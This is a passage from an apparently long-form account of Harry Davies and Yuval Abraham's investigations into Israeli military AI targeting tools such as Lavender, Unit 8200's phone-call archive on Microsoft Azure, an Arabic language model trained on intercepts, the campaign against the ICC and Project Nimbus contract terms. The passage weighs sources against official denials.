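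B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was a man, since Hamas's military wing has no women. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home. Three officers said the IDF attacked junior militants only with unguided bombs, to save more expensive ones, which usually destroyed the whole house.

Two officers said that in the first weeks of the war there was a fixed limit on how many civilians the IDF could kill along with each junior militant. One said the limit was 20 and the other said 15. According to B., it fell from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again. The IDF several times authorised the deaths of more than 100 civilians to kill a senior commander.

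### The IDF's reply

The IDF answered the Guardian in a long statement, saying that some of the claims were "baseless in fact" and that others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and international law. That sentence appears in the Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) but not in the version on the IDF's website.

The IDF denied having any AI system that picked out "terrorist operatives" or tried to predict who was one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about militants, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack. It said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the definitions in international law and the IDF's own additional restrictions. It also said that members of organised armed groups and people directly taking part in hostilities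 were lawful targets, and that its policy on this had not changed during the war.

The IDF also denied applying blanket limits on civilian deaths. It said it assessed the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually, and did not attack when the harm would be excessive. It argued that these assessments should not be judged by a strike's results, because commanders made them with the information they had beforehand. The IDF said it considered the target's surroundings when choosing munitions, and that a clear majority of the munitions it used were guided. It added that developed militaries commonly used unguided bombs, and that aircraft systems made them precise by calculating the release point.

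The IDF said it attacked only military targets, took precautions and investigated exceptional incidents. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields and operating from homes, hospitals, mosques, schools and UN facilities. It rejected outright the claim that it had "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes".

The statement did not mention the 20-second checks or the error rate. The two accounts of the weapons used may both be right. Abraham cited a CNN report that US intelligence estimated about 45 percent of the munitions were unguided. Most would then have been guided, but the IDF could still have used unguided bombs against junior militants. An IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended Lavender again on 7 April, UPI (2024) reported.

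### Yossi Sariel and his book

Two days after the Lavender story, the Guardian named the commander of Unit 8200, whose identity was a state secret in Israel. In *Identity of IDF intelligence chief is revealed by his e-book's digital trail* (2024), Davies and McKernan reported that the commander, Yossi Sariel, wrote *The Human Machine Team*, a 2021 book by "Brigadier General YS". The electronic edition included an anonymous email address that led to a Google account in Sariel's name, and multiple sources confirmed that he wrote the book. Abraham had previously confirmed that the unit's commander wrote it but had not named him.

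The IDF first told the Guardian that Sariel used the address only for matters related to the book. Hours after publication, it told Israeli media that the disclosure was a "mistake" it would look into. Misbar's *Investigative Journalists, Not Arab Hackers, Exposed the Commander of Israel’s Intelligence Unit* (2024) corrected a rumour that an Arab hacker had found him, and also credited Manisha Ganguly, the Guardian's open-source investigator.

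Sariel wrote the book during a sabbatical at the US National Defense University. He argued that people were a "bottleneck" in war because they could not find or approve targets fast enough. He proposed a "target machine" that would combine phone contacts, photographs, social media connections and other data to produce tens of thousands of targets. People would choose the first features to look for, and the machine would later find others on its own. A human would still decide whether to attack. Sariel also predicted that AI could replace 80 percent of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years.

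The book does not name Lavender, but it describes much the same method. It does not show how officers used the system in Gaza. Sariel wanted to keep the human decision, which Abraham's sources said had shrunk to almost nothing.

Sariel announced his resignation in September 2024. He accepted that he had failed to warn of the 7 October attack, according to Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation* (2024). Two former senior commanders told the Post that Unit 8200's focus on AI was a significant reason for the failure. By then, 60 percent of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share a decade earlier. In 2025, the Guardian reported on Sariel's dealings with Microsoft.

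### The video of "Colonel Yoav"

On 11 April 2024 the Guardian published video of a February 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200. The organisers introduced him only as "Colonel Yoav". He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The tool learned from lists of known militants, ranked other people by similarity to them, and let officers set the threshold. He said the unit had used it in the 2021 war to identify Hamas missile squad commanders.

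This is very hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement, eight days earlier, that it had no AI system that identified militants or tried to predict who was one. The denial was in the present tense and the tool dated from 2021, so the IDF could have stopped using the technology, but it did not say that it had. The IDF might also have meant that only a person can formally identify a target, and Colonel Yoav stressed that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". His talk still contradicts the denial that the IDF had a system for predicting who was a militant, but it does not show how carefully people checked the predictions during the war.

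### How far other evidence supports the claims

Nobody outside the IDF has publicly examined Lavender or the Gospel, and most of the officers who described them are anonymous. Their anonymity is understandable, because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, but it makes their claims harder to check. In *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a later +972 Magazine podcast interview, Abraham said he needed at least three sources when he had only testimony. The figure of 37,000 met this standard. The limits on civilian deaths came from two officers, and the 20-second figure came from B. alone.

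Abraham also said that he looks for stories that expose war crimes, and All Israel News noted that +972 and Local Call have a history of activism. Both are reasons for caution about what he chose to publish. But some of his sources are officers who see nothing wrong with what they did. B. defended Lavender, saying "It has proven itself", so he had little reason to discredit it by making up an account of careless checks.

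The Washington Post's investigation is the most useful test because the paper did its own interviews, although some of its anonymous sources could be the same people. Three of the Post's sources confirmed that Lavender scored people by their likelihood of belonging to an armed group. Two said the IDF had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. Another said that at times staff checked only that the target was male, as B. had described. But the Post also reported that vetting recommendations from Lavender and the Gospel took between three minutes and five hours. The 20-second check was probably one officer's experience at one stage of the war, while the broader claim that the IDF cut back its checks has several sources.

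Other accounts also support the reported limits on civilian deaths. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimonies, put the limit at about 15 civilians for each low-level Hamas member, and the New York Times reported a limit of 20 in December 2024. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, said that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. The Post did not give its own figures for the size of Lavender's list or its error rate, so those figures still depend on Abraham's sources.

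Human Rights Watch relied largely on press reports and public statements for its account of Lavender, and said it could not document when or where the IDF used the systems. It confirmed that the IDF had a tool that worked like "Where's Daddy?". It also found data on an IDF evacuation website, apparently posted by accident, that matched press descriptions of the system for tracking where people had gone. The population figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census.

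In *Expedient or Reckless?*, an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Elliott (2024) suggested that both sides could be right, because the IDF was describing how its tools were meant to work and the officers were describing what happened. He noted that the air force reported striking 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours. If ten lawyers were on duty at a time, as he guessed, each would have had about 17 minutes per target. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that Elliott had trusted unnamed sources too readily.

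Elliott's general explanation is convincing, but his arithmetic is weak evidence about Lavender. According to Abraham, the IDF approved the wholesale use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, and many of the earliest targets probably came from the existing target bank.

Sylvia changed his mind after the Lavender story. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI in July 2024, he wrote that the facts "remain contentious" but that the IDF seemed to be using AI to find more targets faster, rather than to choose them more carefully. He reached the same conclusion in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (2025) and noted that the IDF had still not allowed access to its systems. Human Rights Watch stood by its findings in a June 2026 briefing, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*.

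Abraham later reported on an internal Israeli intelligence database which implied that 83 percent of Gaza's dead were civilians. That figure covers the whole war, not just strikes based on Lavender, so it cannot give the system's error rate. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times described a similar use of phone data and AI to choose targets in Lebanon, according to Computer Says Maybe's *Israel’s AI Kill List in Lebanon w/ Nabih Bulos*.

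### The campaign against the ICC

On 20 May 2024 Karim Khan, the ICC's chief prosecutor, announced that he was seeking arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli defence minister Yoav Gallant and Hamas leaders. He also said that attempts to intimidate or improperly influence the court's officials must stop, but did not say who was responsible.

Eight days later the Guardian, +972 and Local Call published an explanation, *Spying, hacking and intimidation*, by Davies, McKernan, Abraham and Meron Rapoport. It reported that Israel had waged a secret "war" against the court for almost a decade. Netanyahu's national security advisers oversaw the surveillance, which involved Unit 8200, the wider military intelligence directorate, the domestic security agency Shin Bet and the foreign intelligence agency Mossad.

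The most serious allegation was that Yossi Cohen, who became head of Mossad in 2016, threatened Khan's predecessor, Fatou Bensouda, in a series of secret meetings, to make her abandon an investigation into war crimes in the Palestinian territories. According to L'Orient Today's *Israel has been threatening and spying on senior ICC officials*, the Guardian had four sources who knew of the threats from Bensouda's official communications. The sources support the claim that she reported threats at the time, but they are not independent witnesses to what Cohen said.

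The reporters based their wider account of surveillance on conversations with more than two dozen people, including current and former Israeli intelligence officers, senior ICC figures and diplomats. The ICC said it knew of "intelligence-gathering activities" against it, but that recent attacks had not reached its core evidence. Netanyahu's office called the allegations false and unfounded, and the IDF denied surveilling the court.

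Davies had a larger documented role in this investigation than in the Lavender story. His name comes first in a byline that is not alphabetical, and the International Journalism Festival says he spent several years reporting on the ICC. The News Media Association's *Spying, Hacking and Intimidation* (2025) describes the story as the culmination of months of work by Davies and his colleagues at +972 and Local Call. The story won a UK Press Award in 2025, and the judges called it "brave and collaborative journalism".

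Davies also contributed reporting to *Israel Maneuvered to Prevent Disclosure of State Secrets* (Rueckert and Pfenniger, July 2024), which used leaked justice ministry files to show how Israel had intervened in WhatsApp's American lawsuit against NSO, the Israeli company that sells the Pegasus phone spyware. Israel ordered the seizure of documents from NSO's offices and obtained a gag order to keep the seizure secret.

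## Cloud companies and mass surveillance, 2025 to 2026

Yossi Sariel of Unit 8200 predicted, in the book that Davies and McKernan traced to him in 2024, that armies would come to rely on cloud companies much as they do on weapons manufacturers. During 2025 Davies and Yuval Abraham reported on the Israeli military's reliance on Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The Guardian published their investigations jointly with +972 Magazine and Local Call, and one investigation led Microsoft to withdraw services from Unit 8200.

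### Microsoft's wartime business

The first article, *Revealed* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), appeared on 23 January 2025 and drew on interviews and on leaked records from Israel's defence ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. Drop Site News had also obtained some of the documents and published its own story.

Microsoft had lost the main Israeli government cloud contract, Project Nimbus, to Google and Amazon in 2021, but it kept a large military business through Azure, its cloud service. When Israel invaded Gaza, the IDF needed more computing capacity than it had, so it bought more from commercial providers. In the first six months of the war, its average monthly use of Azure storage was 60 percent higher than in the four months before. By March 2024, its monthly use of Azure's machine learning tools was 64 times the September 2023 level. The article did not give the starting amount,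 which may have been small, so the increase does not show how heavily the IDF used the tools.

The defence ministry also agreed to buy 19,000 hours of engineering support and consultancy between October 2023 and June 2024, for about $10 million. Microsoft's engineers helped intelligence units, including Unit 8200, to use cloud systems. Ofek, an air force unit that manages lists of potential bombing targets, used Microsoft's communications and messaging software.

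The IDF's AI purchases included translation and speech-to-text tools, and access to GPT-4, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT. At one point in 2024, OpenAI's products made up a quarter of the machine learning tools the IDF used on Azure. OpenAI said it "does not have a partnership with the IDF". This is consistent with the documents, because the military bought access through Microsoft. Davies and Abraham could not establish whether the models had supported combat or intelligence work. Microsoft, the IDF and the defence ministry declined to comment.

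### A language model trained on intercepted conversations

In March 2025 the three outlets reported that Unit 8200 was building its own large language model, a type of AI that generates and analyses text. +972 Magazine credits Davies as a contributor to its article *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*.

The military had set up a team to explore the technology after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or let the unit install it on a closed internal system. Existing models also handled formal written Arabic but not the spoken dialects that Palestinians use on the phone, and few transcripts of everyday speech exist online. Unit 8200 had intercepted as many conversations as it needed. One source explained that even a call telling someone to come outside was useful for training, although it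 had no intelligence value.

The project advanced after 7 October 2023, when reservists who worked on language models at technology companies joined the unit. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees took part during reserve duty. He said officers could ask such a system whether two people had ever met, instead of searching several databases, but warned that the answers often make no sense.

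Three security sources confirmed that the model existed, and the project's apparent leader, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, had described it in a public lecture in 2024. He said the team had tried to collect "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic". One source said the training data contained 100 billion words. The model was still in training in late 2024, and the reporters did not know whether the military had started using it.

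Unit 8200 already used smaller models to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and search them for keywords. With these models, commanders in the West Bank who knew no Arabic could read intercepted material and choose people to arrest. One source said people were sometimes arrested only because a division commander wanted "100 arrests per month". Several sources said a vague suspicion was often enough for administrative detention, which is imprisonment without charge for renewable six-month periods. A more accurate model would therefore not necessarily reduce the number of arrests.

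The IDF did not answer the outlets' specific questions, citing the sensitivity of the information. It said professionals led a "rigorous process" for using any technological tool, to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

### The archive of phone calls

The largest investigation, *‘A million calls an hour’*, appeared in the Guardian on 6 August 2025. It reported that Unit 8200 had been using Azure since 2022 to store recordings of millions of mobile phone calls that Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank made each day. The reporters used leaked Microsoft documents and interviewed 11 people from the company and Israeli military intelligence.

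Israel controls much of the Palestinian telephone network and had long intercepted calls, but officers previously had to select a person before they could record that person's calls. With the new system, they could record almost everyone and decide later whose calls to play back. They usually kept calls for about a month, and longer when they wanted to.

Sariel had started moving towards this approach after a wave of attacks in 2015 by young Palestinians, many of them unknown to the security services. An officer who worked for him described his response as "tracking everyone, all the time". One system from that period, which the unit still used in 2025, scanned every text message between Palestinians in the West Bank and gave it a risk rating based on suspicious words. Audio takes up far more space than text, and the unit concluded that the military's servers could not hold an entire population's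 calls.

In late 2021 Sariel, by then the unit's commander, took the problem to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters near Seattle. According to Microsoft's internal records, Sariel wanted to move up to 70 percent of the unit's data to Azure, including top secret material. Nadella suggested starting with certain "workloads" and moving gradually towards that figure, and called the partnership "so critical".

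Microsoft said that Nadella attended only the last ten minutes, that nobody discussed the content of the data with him, and that it was "not accurate" to say he personally supported the project. The records are hard to reconcile with the denial that he supported the project, but they do not contradict Microsoft's claim that he did not know what the unit would store. Sariel apparently spoke of "sensitive workloads" and did not mention Palestinian phone calls.

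Microsoft's engineers then helped create a separate area within Azure for the unit, with extra security. One document from early 2022 described daily contact between the two sides. Microsoft said it "did not build or consult with Unit 8200" on a surveillance system, which could be true if its staff worked only on secure storage. Its claim to have "no information" about the kind of data is weaker, because the documents suggest that its engineers knew the material would include audio files. Some Israeli employees, including Unit 8200 veterans, also appear to have known what the unit hoped to achieve.

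Officers described the project's ambition as "a million calls an hour". At that rate, the unit would record 24 million calls a day, or more than four for each of the roughly 5.3 million people in the two territories. The phrase probably referred to a goal or a busy hour, so the article's wording, millions of calls a day, is safer to use.

By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Azure servers in the Netherlands, according to the files, with less in Ireland. The Guardian described this as equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, which works out at

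11,500,000,000 megabytes ÷ 200,000,000 hours = 57.5 megabytes an hour.

This is almost exactly the size of uncompressed telephone-quality sound, which has 8,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample. The conversion is reasonable, but it does not show that all the data were audio. The documents also do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Abraham (2025) noted in *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* that dozens of army units bought Microsoft's cloud services.

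Sources later told the Guardian that the call archive amounted to as much as 8,000 terabytes, which would be about 139 million hours at the same sound quality. If the archive held only a month of calls, it would contain more than 50 minutes of recordings a day for every resident, including small children. More likely, the unit kept many calls for longer, or the archive also contained other material.

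Three Unit 8200 sources said the archive had helped officers prepare deadly air strikes in Gaza. One said that before an attack on someone in a crowded area, officers would examine the calls of people nearby. Sources also said that some in the unit claimed colleagues had used the information to blackmail or detain people in the West Bank, or to justify killing them afterwards. One source said that when the military wanted to arrest someone without sufficient grounds, the archive was "where they find the excuse". The leaked documents support the account of the storage, but the claims about how the archive was used depend on these sources.

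Several sources also said the system had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis, although it did not prevent those of 7 October. The IDF told the Guardian it worked with companies under "legally supervised agreements" and followed international law in countering terrorism and protecting Israel's citizens. Sariel declined to comment.

### How Microsoft changed its position

Microsoft had already investigated once. On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and an outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI tools to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

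Those limits do not explain why the reviewers missed an archive on Microsoft's own servers. More likely, they missed it because the company did not look at customers' files and relied on what its employees told it. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel’s use* that senior people at Microsoft became concerned after the August article that some staff in Israel had not been fully open about what they knew.

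On 15 August 2025 Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, saying the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) said the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

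The company had examined only its own records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents, so Smith did not confirm that the files were intercepted calls. But sources told the Guardian that the company had privately informed Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated Microsoft's terms by storing surveillance data on Azure.

Abraham (2025) described Microsoft's decision as the first known case of a major American technology company withdrawing any product from the Israeli military since the war began. It came 50 days after the article. By comparison, Facebook promised "swift action" in 2015 but waited more than a year for Cambridge Analytica to certify that it had deleted the data. Microsoft's decision probably did little to protect the people in the recordings, because Unit 8200 appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, according to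 *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of the Guardian's report. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the archive to Amazon Web Services. Amazon and the IDF did not respond to the Guardian's questions.

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, who had headed its Israeli sales and marketing subsidiary for four years, was leaving. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* linked his departure to an internal investigation of the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry and reported that Microsoft France would take over its management. Several other managers left. Sources told Davies and Abraham that the investigation had examined how some employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between their duties to Microsoft and their support for the military after 7 October. Some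 employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists.

Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company said that Covington's findings had not changed since September and promised to vet national security contracts more closely before signing them. It also said it would review how it oversees employees with security clearances from foreign governments, reconsider sensitive projects when circumstances change, and give staff more guidance. Employees can now anonymously report concerns about the use of its technology.

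The review of clearances may matter most, because an employee with a clearance may be unable to tell headquarters what a customer is doing. But Microsoft still did not say what the archive contained, and its summary did not mention the departures in Israel. It also stood by its refusal to look at customers' files in such investigations, so it will continue to depend on employees or outsiders to notice misuse.

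Microsoft continues to supply the defence ministry with software, professional services, Azure storage and computing, and AI services including translation. It also works with the Israeli government on cybersecurity. On 7 December 2026 a coalition of legal and human rights groups sent the company a second warning about its remaining contracts, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

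Politico reported the same day on a complaint to the Dutch data protection authority about another system, an app called Al-Munaseq. The complainants allege that a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands helps to run the app and that the Israeli military uses it to monitor Palestinians in the West Bank, according to Yakın Doğu Haber's *Sızdırılan belgeler Microsoft'un İsrail'in gözetleme altyapısındaki rolünü ortaya çıkardı* (2026).

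### Google, Amazon and the Nimbus contract

In October 2025 Davies and Abraham reported on the terms that Google and Amazon had accepted in 2021 to win Project Nimbus. The contract barred both companies from suspending Israel's access to their cloud services, even if they decided that Israel had broken their terms of service. Israel therefore had less reason to fear being cut off by Amazon than by Microsoft, which had just used its own terms of service to disable Unit 8200's storage.

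The contract also required Google and Amazon to secretly signal the Israeli government if a foreign court ordered them to hand over Israeli data and forbade them to tell Israel. The company receiving the order had to pay the government a sum based on the foreign country's telephone dialling code, which was 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). If the company could not reveal even the country, it had to pay 100,000 shekels.

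Such a payment would reveal to Israel what the court had ordered the company to keep secret. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry denied that it made companies break the law. The reporting established what the contract required, but not that either company had ever sent a signal.

### Davies on AI and surveillance

Noa Yachot interviewed Davies and Abraham for The Guardian's *‘Data is control’*, published on 30 December 2025. Davies said that signals intelligence agencies had long collected more than their staff could process, and that this had acted as "a kind of restraint" on mass surveillance. He thought AI was now removing that restraint by letting an agency such as Unit 8200 make sense of material it had struggled to use.

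The smaller language models in the West Bank are good evidence for this, because they let commanders search and read calls without Arabic-speaking analysts. But the Azure story shows that storage was a separate limit, which Unit 8200 overcame by renting space. Davies also emphasised in the interview that the cloud companies were valuable to the military partly because they let it store and process vast amounts of raw intelligence.

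He said that other Western militaries were very interested in how Israel had fought in Gaza and integrated these technologies. He suspected that American operations in the Caribbean at the time also relied on cloud companies, but added, "We don't know for sure". He said that after a year of reporting on the Israeli system, he and Abraham "still just have glimpses" of it.

Davies believed that pressure from employees had played "some role" in Microsoft's decision. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation, disagreed. Its paper *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* attributed Microsoft's actions to outside journalism and the legal review that followed, not to staff criticism or whistleblowing. The article of 6 August clearly prompted the review, but the journalism relied on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company. Employees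 had also been protesting for months, and one had interrupted a speech by Nadella in May.

Abraham made stronger claims in the same interview, saying that AI had allowed Israel to achieve the results of carpet bombing while keeping the legitimacy of a targeted attack. He said the scale of destruction mattered more to him than the software's mistakes, and that if the International Court of Justice ruled that Israel had committed genocide, people would ask which companies had contributed. Davies did not make these arguments. He discussed surveillance and war but not the broader risks of AI.

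### The award and other work in 2026

Davies and Abraham won the technology prize at the British Journalism Awards on 11 December 2025. The judges said the pair's work had "changed the narrative about Silicon Valley's relationship with the Israeli military" and embarrassed one of the world's biggest companies (Tobitt, 2025, *British Journalism Awards winners 2025*). The awards covered work published up to the end of August, so the Nimbus article was not eligible. Amazon, one of the companies in that article, sponsored the category.

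In 2026 Davies also reported on US immigration enforcement's use of Azure, on the ICC prosecutor Karim Khan, and on US military trials in Britain.
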